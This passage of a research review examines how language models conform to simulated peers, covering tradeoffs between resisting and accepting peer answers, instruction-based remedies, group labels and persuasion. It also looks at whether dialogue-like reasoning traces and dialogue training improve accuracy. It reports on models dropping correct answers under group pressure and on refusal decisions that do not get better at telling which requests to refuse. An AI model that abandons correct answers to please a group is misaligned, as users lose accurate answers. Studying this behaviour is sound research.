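A model that never yields has a resistance of 1 and a receptivity of 0, so it scores 70, the same as it scored alone. A model that always copies its peers scores 80. The table also includes two models with the average resistance and receptivity that Hussain and Nielbo measured on MMLU, one given no special instructions and one told to reconsider the question on its own merits. The last column repeats the calculation for peers who are right half the time.

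| Model | Resistance | Receptivity | Score, peers 80% right | Score, peers 50% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 100% | 0% | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Always copies | 0% | 100% | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| No special instruction | 74.9% | 59.6% | 80.8 | 70.2 |
| Told to reconsider | 82.8% | 44.3% | 78.2 | 70.6 |

The stubborn model would get a perfect mark in an experiment with only wrong peers, although it can't learn from anyone. The instruction to reconsider lowers this model's score by 2.6 points when its peers are good and raises it by less than half a point when they are poor, yet it looks like an improvement in an experiment with only wrong peers.

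Studies disagree about whether models are more easily swayed by right peers or wrong ones. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four small open models with six simulated peers. The models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers when the peers were unanimously wrong, up from 15.6% when the peers were divided. Unanimously right peers had a smaller effect. The models then corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, up from 32.7% with divided peers.

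The comparison favours the claim in the paper's title. In the divided group, three of the six peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the models had received much of the available help before the experimenters made the group unanimous. The questions a model misses are also harder, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge. On all three tests in Hussain and Nielbo's data, unanimous peers were more likely to correct a wrong answer than to overturn a right one. I would not conclude that language models are generally easier to mislead than to correct.

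### Instructions that trade one for the other

Hussain and Nielbo tested six remedies for conformity, four of them adapted from Zhu et al. and Weng et al. The table shows how each changed resistance and receptivity on MMLU, in percentage points.

| Remedy | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| One peer gives a different wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| "Focus only on the question itself" | +5.1 | −5.8 |
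| Tell the model it is a confident, independent expert | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Change only for a specific reason | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Reconsider the question on its own merits | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Work through the question step by step first | +2.6 | +2.2 |

The first five remedies required an immediate answer, and each increased resistance but reduced receptivity. Their results, and those for no remedy, lie close to a straight line on a graph of resistance against receptivity. Hussain and Nielbo explain that a wrong peer and a right one look the same in the prompt, so an instruction can make a model trust its peers less but can't help it choose which of them to trust. The line is only approximate, and the instruction to focus on the question lies about two points of resistance above it on MMLU, compared with 3.3 points for working step by step.

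Reasoning first gives the model another basis for its answer. Across all of MMLU, its gains were too small to distinguish from chance. But in the 20 subjects where a model can usually derive the answer, such as mathematics, physics and formal logic, resistance rose from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. In subjects that depend on recall, neither changed much. On GPQA, where these models rarely completed a correct derivation, and on SimpleQA, where there is nothing to derive, reasoning raised resistance and lowered receptivity, as the other remedies did.

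Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after seeing the pattern, though a rater who had not seen the results sorted 56 of the 57 the same way. A more serious problem is that, with one exception, the models reasoned only when they could also see their peers' answers. A model that first guessed wrong could then work out the answer by itself, and this would count as receptivity even if the model had ignored the group. Reasoning helped the models reach the right answers in these subjects, but it may not have made them better at learning from others.

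Unlike these instructions, training can teach a model both to resist wrong answers and to accept right ones. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) compares models trained on only one of these skills with models trained on both. Models trained only to resist lost the ability to accept correct answers, and models trained only to accept generally became worse at resisting wrong ones. Training on both gave the best overall accuracy. When a strong model discussed questions with a weaker one, this training also kept the team's accuracy high whichever model spoke first.

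### Frontier models and plausible answers

The models in these studies are mostly small or old. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six recent ones, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. To learn which words each model preferred, they asked it 100 times to fill the blank in a phrase such as "the ___ destruction of the rainforest". Then they asked it to choose between two words, first without mentioning anyone else's answer, and then after telling it that the other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

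All six models conformed to the group. When ten participants picked a word other than the model's favourite that the model had also used regularly, that word's share of the model's choices rose by 49 percentage points on average. The rise was 30 points for a word the model had never produced but that was close in meaning to its favourite, and zero for a word far in meaning. Five participants produced most of the effect, and a single participant raised the share of the model's own alternatives by 22 points.

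People seem to behave differently, since Asch never found an error so large that nobody went along with it. But these sentences have no single right answer. Changing "relentless" to a near-synonym because everyone else prefers it isn't a mistake, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether a frontier model would give up a correct answer. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou warn that a group might still lead a model far from its own view through a series of small, plausible steps.

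### Who the peers are

Soffer and colleagues asked 12 open-weight models questions with one right answer and told them that seven peers had all chosen the same answer, which was wrong. In some trials they also labelled the participants by group, using an arbitrary colour (blue or green), AI or human, or model family. Without labels, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The next table shows how this rate changed with the majority's group, and when an eighth peer, an ally, gave the right answer.

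| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

The models followed their own group more and the other group less. People do the same, but far more strongly. In a 1990 experiment that Soffer and colleagues cite, conformity was 58% with a majority from the participant's own group and 8% with one from another group. Oddly, when the models' own group was wrong, a correct answer from the other group made the models more likely to follow their own group. By contrast, in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, where nobody had a group, replacing one of four assistants that answered wrongly with one that answered correctly reduced conformity on all three tests.

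The colours had the largest effect of the three labels, cutting conformity to the other group's answer to 4.2%. They were arbitrary, so they gave the models no evidence about whether an answer was right, whereas an author's university might be a fair guide to a paper's quality. A majority labelled as human had about as much influence as an unlabelled one. Soffer and colleagues tested only wrong majorities, so their results don't show whether models also reject correct answers from the other colour, though one would expect them to.

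Titles and credentials also had an effect. Calling the peers "safety-aligned" raised conformity to 19.6%, and describing them as not safety-aligned lowered it to 6.2%. In Qu and colleagues' divided groups, giving one peer a title such as "team leader" raised the share of correct answers that models abandoned from 15.6% to 20.6%. When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason before answering, conformity to an unlabelled majority fell by half, to 6.7%, and most of the differences between groups became too small to detect.

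### Conformity or persuasion

A model that changes its answer after hearing from others may have been persuaded by their arguments, or it may have changed for reasons unrelated to them. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated these possibilities using five copies of GPT-4o, which answered 4,900 questions from a harder version of MMLU. The copies disagreed on 1,048 questions, and the analysis covers 1,040 of these. Each copy then answered these questions again under three separate conditions: with no information about the others, with the others' answers, and with their answers and reasoning.

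The copies changed 37% of their answers with no information about the others, so a study without this control could mistake a lot of instability for conformity. Of the 3,277 answers that stayed the same in this control, 960 (29.3%) changed to a peer's answer when the copy saw only the others' answers, which Hao and colleagues call strict conformity. Another 487 changed to a peer's answer only when the copy could also read the others' reasoning, which is closer to persuasion.

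| Kind of change | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict conformity | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Only after reading the reasoning | 146 | 166 | 175 |

The changes that needed an argument were no better than those that didn't. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the second row contains only cases where the bare answers hadn't changed the model's answer. But it shows that being persuaded doesn't guarantee getting closer to the truth.

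Conformity did less harm here than in experiments with scripted wrong peers, because real peers are sometimes right. But of the wrong answers that had stayed the same on reconsideration, 49% came from copies with no correct peer. After allowing for how many peers supported the original answer, copies were more likely to adopt an available correct answer than to abandon a correct answer of their own.

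Reading one another's reasoning did not improve the group's decisions more than reconsidering alone did. A majority vote was right on 76.2% of the 4,900 questions at first. This rose to 77.4% after each copy had reconsidered alone, and to the same 77.4% after the copies had read one another's reasoning, which used 57% more text. Compared with reconsidering alone, the exchange corrected 107 majority verdicts and made another 107 wrong.

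In another experiment, Hao and colleagues kept a peer's wrong answer fixed and varied what came with it. They chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so the rates below are higher than normal, at least for that model.

| What the peer gave | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer and a claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
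| The answer and text that didn't address the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The answer and a plausible wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

GPT-4o became more likely to adopt the answer when the accompanying text only looked like reasoning. DeepSeek became less likely to, which suggests it was sensitive to whether the text addressed the question. But a specific wrong argument misled all three models more often than empty text did. A model that attends to arguments is harder to fool with empty text, but it still has to detect the flaw in a plausible argument.

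The format of a discussion can also change how conformist a model appears. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, had pairs of models assign blame in 1,000 personal disputes from Reddit. When both models gave a verdict before seeing the other's, GPT-4.1 later changed its own in at most 3.1% of disputes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs in 28% to 41%. But when the models spoke in turn, so that GPT-4.1 could see another model's answer before giving its own, its verdicts depended strongly on what earlier speakers had said. The disputes have no ground truth, so neither keeping a verdict nor following earlier speakers counts as an error.

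### What could produce the same results

The conformity tests compare finished models without varying their training data. The balanced training described above shows that examples can change how a model responds to persuasion, but its developers chose those examples for that purpose, so it doesn't show what a model would learn from ordinary meetings or forum threads.

Some of the measured conformity may come from repetition rather than social influence. When four peers agree, the same answer appears in the prompt four times, and a model may simply copy what it has just read. Hussain and Nielbo did not include a control that repeats an answer without attributing it to anyone. If that control produced the same effect, there would be less reason to attribute the conformity to training on records of people agreeing.

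Models' training data may also include descriptions of the experiment itself. Zhu and colleagues' prompt told the model it was a participant in an experiment, and then several other participants gave the same wrong answer. Psychology textbooks describe this setup and its outcome. A model trained on such accounts could reproduce Asch's result, or the effect of arbitrary groups that Soffer and colleagues tested, without learning either behavior from real discussions.

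Two of the models Hussain and Nielbo tested have openly documented training data. OLMo 2 abandoned 31.6% of its correct MMLU answers when the group disagreed, and Apertus abandoned 19.5%. The two models differ in size and assistant training as well as in their data, so the gap can't show whether group discussions in the training text contributed to it.

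## Reasoning models trained on dialogue

A reasoning model writes out its working at length, in a reasoning trace, before it answers. Developers usually train models to reason this way by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The traces often read like a conversation in which one speaker suggests something, another objects with a remark such as "Wait, that can't be right", and a better suggestion follows.

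Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that reasoning models outperform ordinary ones partly because they simulate several voices that question and correct one another, much as Mercier and Sperber think people reason best in groups. If so, records of people arguing might teach a model how to search for an answer, even when the people never found it.

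### Counting questions and objections

Kim and colleagues gave two reasoning models and four ordinary assistants 8,262 problems from standard tests of logic, mathematics, science and instruction-following. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read each reasoning trace and counted four behaviours: asking and answering a question, shifting to a different approach, conflict between views, and reconciling those views. Its counts matched those of a human rater most closely for conflict (0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement) and least closely for questions (0.63).

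The main comparison is between DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary assistant built on the same base model. The last column shows how much more likely R1 was than V3 to show a behaviour more than once on the same problem, adjusted for trace length.

| Behaviour | Average count, R1 | Average count, V3 | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 6.74 | 3.07 | +34.5 points |
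| Shift of view | 3.47 | 1.09 | +21.3 points |
| Conflict | 3.19 | 1.50 | +1.2 points |
| Reconciliation | 1.97 | 0.61 | +19.1 points |

Conflict is the behaviour most central to the idea of an internal debate, but the adjusted difference in conflict between R1 and its ordinary counterpart could be due to chance (p = 0.127). The other reasoning model, QwQ-32B, showed 29.3 points more conflict than its ordinary counterpart. In a separate count, R1 expressed agreement more often than disagreement (3.59 times per trace against 2.56).

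Kim and colleagues also estimate that social behaviour accounts for about 8 points of the reasoning models' 26-point advantage in accuracy. But the components they list add up to only 14 points, and this kind of analysis can't show that the conversation made the models more accurate.

Gemini also divided each trace into separate voices. To check how accurately it did this, the researchers gave it transcripts of 1,196 human debates, each with two to eight participants, with the speakers' names removed and the speeches run together. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers. It assigned 82% of the text to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four.

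The judge can therefore tell real speakers apart. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the check doesn't show whether the judge would find only one voice in a text by one person. This gap is serious because the judge's instructions list words such as "but" and "wait", and moves from calculating to checking, as signs of a new perspective. The judge could count a student who does a sum, writes "wait" and corrects it as two voices. Running it on worked solutions by single authors would show how often it makes this mistake.

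### Making a model express surprise

Kim and colleagues next tried to change the behaviour directly, in a small Llama model derived from R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. They chose a feature that responds to expressions of surprise or realisation such as "Oh!". About 66% of its activations occurred in conversational text. As the model wrote each token, they added the feature's direction, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the model's activations, much as Yang and colleagues did with their direction for sycophancy.

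The test was Countdown, an arithmetic game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. On 1,024 such puzzles, accuracy rose from 27.1% without steering to 54.8% at a steering strength of +10, and fell to 23.8% at −10. Positive steering also increased all four conversational behaviours, and the model checked its results against the target about six more times per trace.

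Steering with randomly chosen conversational features raised accuracy only 4.2 percentage points more than steering with random non-conversational ones. Most of this gain must therefore come from something more specific to the surprise feature than its link to conversation.

Persistence is one possible explanation for the rise from 27.1% to 54.8%. In the example Kim and colleagues print, the model has to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, it wrote one short paragraph and divided by 2.5, which wasn't among the numbers. With steering, it tried many combinations, often starting with "Wait", until it found (46 + 54) + (52 − 77). A model that makes more attempts should solve more puzzles, whatever wording it uses. The comparison doesn't adjust for the number of attempts, but a test that allowed the unsteered model as many would.

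Other work gives reason to doubt the labels that researchers attach to such features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that seemed to represent reasoning, in 22 combinations of models, layers and datasets. Inserting a few associated words into unrelated text activated 45% to 90% of the features. These features were chosen for their link to reasoning rather than conversation, so the result doesn't apply directly to the surprise feature, but it makes it plausible that the surprise feature represents a habit of writing "oh" or "wait" rather than a change of speaker. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, a commentary on LessWrong, adds that steering might increase conversation and accuracy separately, through some shared internal process.

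### Dialogues before reinforcement learning

The training experiment comes closer to showing what a model learns from discussion. Kim and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model write 3,600 dialogues in which two, three or four characters solve a problem together. They prompted the model to give each character a personality and an area of expertise, discouraged excessive politeness, and noted that disagreement can help. They selected 600 dialogues that reached the correct answer and, for each of those problems, had the same model write a monologue that also reached the correct answer.

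The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a three-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 500 of the dialogues and another on the matching monologues, and left a third copy as it was. All three then went through 250 steps of reinforcement learning on Countdown. A correct answer earned 90% of the reward and the correct format earned the rest, so nothing rewarded conversation. They repeated the experiment with a Llama model of the same size. The table's early figure for the untouched Qwen copy comes from *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*.

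| Model | RL step | No fine-tuning | Monologues first | Dialogues first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 40 | 6% | 28% | 38% |
| Llama | 70 | | 5% | 11% |
| Llama | 150 | | 18% | 40% |

By step 40, the Qwen copy trained on dialogues was 32 points ahead of the untouched copy, and the copy trained on monologues was 22 points ahead. About two thirds of the early advantage therefore came from training on worked solutions in either format, and the dialogue format added the other ten points.

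For Qwen, the gap between dialogues and monologues almost closed by the end of training, so the dialogues made learning faster without making the final model much better. The results for Llama are less clear. Kim and colleagues write in their main text that the monologue version levelled off at around 18%, but in a figure caption they write that the two versions eventually converged. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* reads the curves as converging for Qwen but not for Llama. The abstract of *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* on the ICML website claims faster improvement only over base models and doesn't mention monologues. The evidence for a lasting advantage therefore comes from one small model, Llama.

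The untouched Qwen copy also became more conversational as its accuracy rose to about 58%, with more frequent questions and conflicts although nothing rewarded them. At step 120, the judge found two voices in an attempt to make 14 from 3, 56, 66 and 44. One tried sums and the other commented on the failures ("Again, no luck"). But the exchange lacked the checking that makes discussion useful. The trace contains 56 + 66 + 44 − 3 three times in different orders, with the total given as 164 once and 163 another time, and neither voice points out the discrepancy.

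### From arithmetic to political claims

Kim and colleagues also tested whether training on arithmetic dialogues helps with a different subject. They fine-tuned models on Countdown dialogues, this time written by GPT-4.1, then used reinforcement learning to train them to judge 23,299 claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, sorted into true, half true and false. The models trained on dialogues improved faster early on than models with no fine-tuning.

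This experiment had no monologue version. On Countdown, monologues alone produced most of the early gain over the untouched model, so they might have done the same here. The result suggests that practice at writing out reasoning can carry over to another subject, but it provides no evidence that the practice has to involve several speakers.

### Several speakers or one careful one

The dialogues and monologues differed in content as well as in the number of speakers. In one printed example, two speakers look for the smallest possible sum of two numbers whose greatest common divisor is 8 and whose least common multiple is 112. The first speaker wrongly rules out a pair of factors, 2 and 7. The second objects that 2 and 7 have no common factor, and the first admits the mistake. The monologue on the same problem doesn't contain the mistake, so it gives no example of how to recover from it.

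A monologue could include the correction "wait, 2 and 7 have no common factor" and teach the same lesson. The experiment lacks a comparison with monologues that contain the same mistakes and corrections as the dialogues. If a model trained on these learned as fast as one trained on dialogues, the extra speakers would be unnecessary. But correction may not explain the whole difference, because the other two printed dialogues contain no disagreement. Length could also matter, and Kim and colleagues describe a step to keep lengths comparable for Llama only.

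*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) studied many of the same habits without treating them as social. A small reasoning model attempted each of 250 mathematics problems eight times. Among attempts at the same problem, those that included a self-correction were right 26.7 percentage points more often than those that didn't. Attempts that expressed doubt were no more accurate than the rest, yet across 15 small models, reasoning training was associated with a large increase in expressions of doubt. The results suggest that finding an error matters more than expressing doubt, though the judge saw the correct answers as it labelled the traces, which may have influenced its labels.

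Researchers disagree about which models reason in dialogue. *DialogueReason* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) treats QwQ-32B as a typical monologue reasoner and its repeated "Wait..." as a sign that it keeps losing track of its reasoning. Kim and colleagues count such remarks in the same model as conflict between perspectives.

Shu and colleagues tested QwQ by putting several unrelated problems into one prompt. Its accuracy on problems from a difficult mathematics competition fell from 74.4% with one problem at a time to 47.7% with five and 26.7% with ten. Sometimes it answered only the first problem, or tried to reuse the first problem's method on the next. The researchers then used reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards to train QwQ and a Qwen base model to reason as a conversation between named agents. The dialogue model beat the monologue model on the more complex combined prompts.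 Using several agents may help a model keep tasks separate, which is a different benefit from having one agent catch another's mistake.

Kim and colleagues don't take sides on whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining such a discussion. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* lists three possibilities that fit their evidence. The model may have learned that certain phrases help it reason, it may represent several distinct reasoners internally, or it may be combining hypotheses in a way that happens to look like conversation.

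Some researchers doubt that the traces matter much. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) quotes the complaint that much of the text is useless and can be removed. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) tested this for decisions about whether to refuse a request by cutting traces short at several points. The thinking largely justified a decision that was already evident at the start. It also tended to make models either more compliant or more likely to refuse, without making them better at telling which requests to refuse. A trace that looks like a debate may therefore be justifying a conclusion the model had reached by the first line. The same need not be true of arithmetic, where a model can discover an error by doing the sum.

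### Discussions that end in the wrong place

Every dialogue in the Countdown comparison ended with the group agreeing on the correct answer. A model trained on these dialogues could learn either to look for the truth or to stop when everyone agrees, and both habits would produce the same text. Records of human deliberation are not filtered for correct answers. In DeliData, for example, two thirds of the final answers to the card puzzle were wrong.

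The reinforcement learning that followed would also have discouraged any habit of settling for a wrong consensus, because wrong answers received no accuracy reward. The experiment therefore shows that dialogue can be a good starting point for training that rewards correctness, but not what a model learns if training ends with imitation of the dialogue.

James Evans, one of the paper's authors, told VentureBeat (*AI models that simulate internal debate dramatically improve accuracy*) that dialogues leading to wrong answers prepared models for reinforcement learning just as well as dialogues leading to right ones. The interview includes no figures. If the finding holds, human records could be useful for training even when the group reached the wrong conclusion, because a model could still learn from the questions and objections that came before it.

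VentureBeat goes further and advises companies to stop discarding messy engineering logs and Slack threads. The experiment only weakly supports that advice, because a model wrote the dialogues under instructions to focus on the puzzle and not be too polite. People in an office thread may agree with a manager or approve a change without reading it. The advice also depends on later rewarding the model for correct answers, and many workplace discussions provide no way to do that.

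*Position* (2026) argues for learning from conversation and holds that a social approach can refine reasoning even on questions with no single correct answer. It cites a proof that a model can improve by checking its own reasoning, but the proof assumes a limit on how often the checks are wrong. Agreement among speakers doesn't ensure that limit, because they may all share the same mistake.

*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) makes better use of disagreement. It has a model answer each question several times, keeps the questions on which the answers differ, and trains the model both to solve those questions and to judge between the competing answers. The reward for solving a question depends on whether the final answer is correct, not on how many attempts agree.

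Human discussions of problems with known answers would allow a similar test. A researcher could fine-tune one copy of a small model on discussions from DeliData groups that chose the right cards and another on discussions from groups that chose the wrong ones, then train both for correctness on other logic puzzles. If Evans is right, the two copies should learn equally fast.
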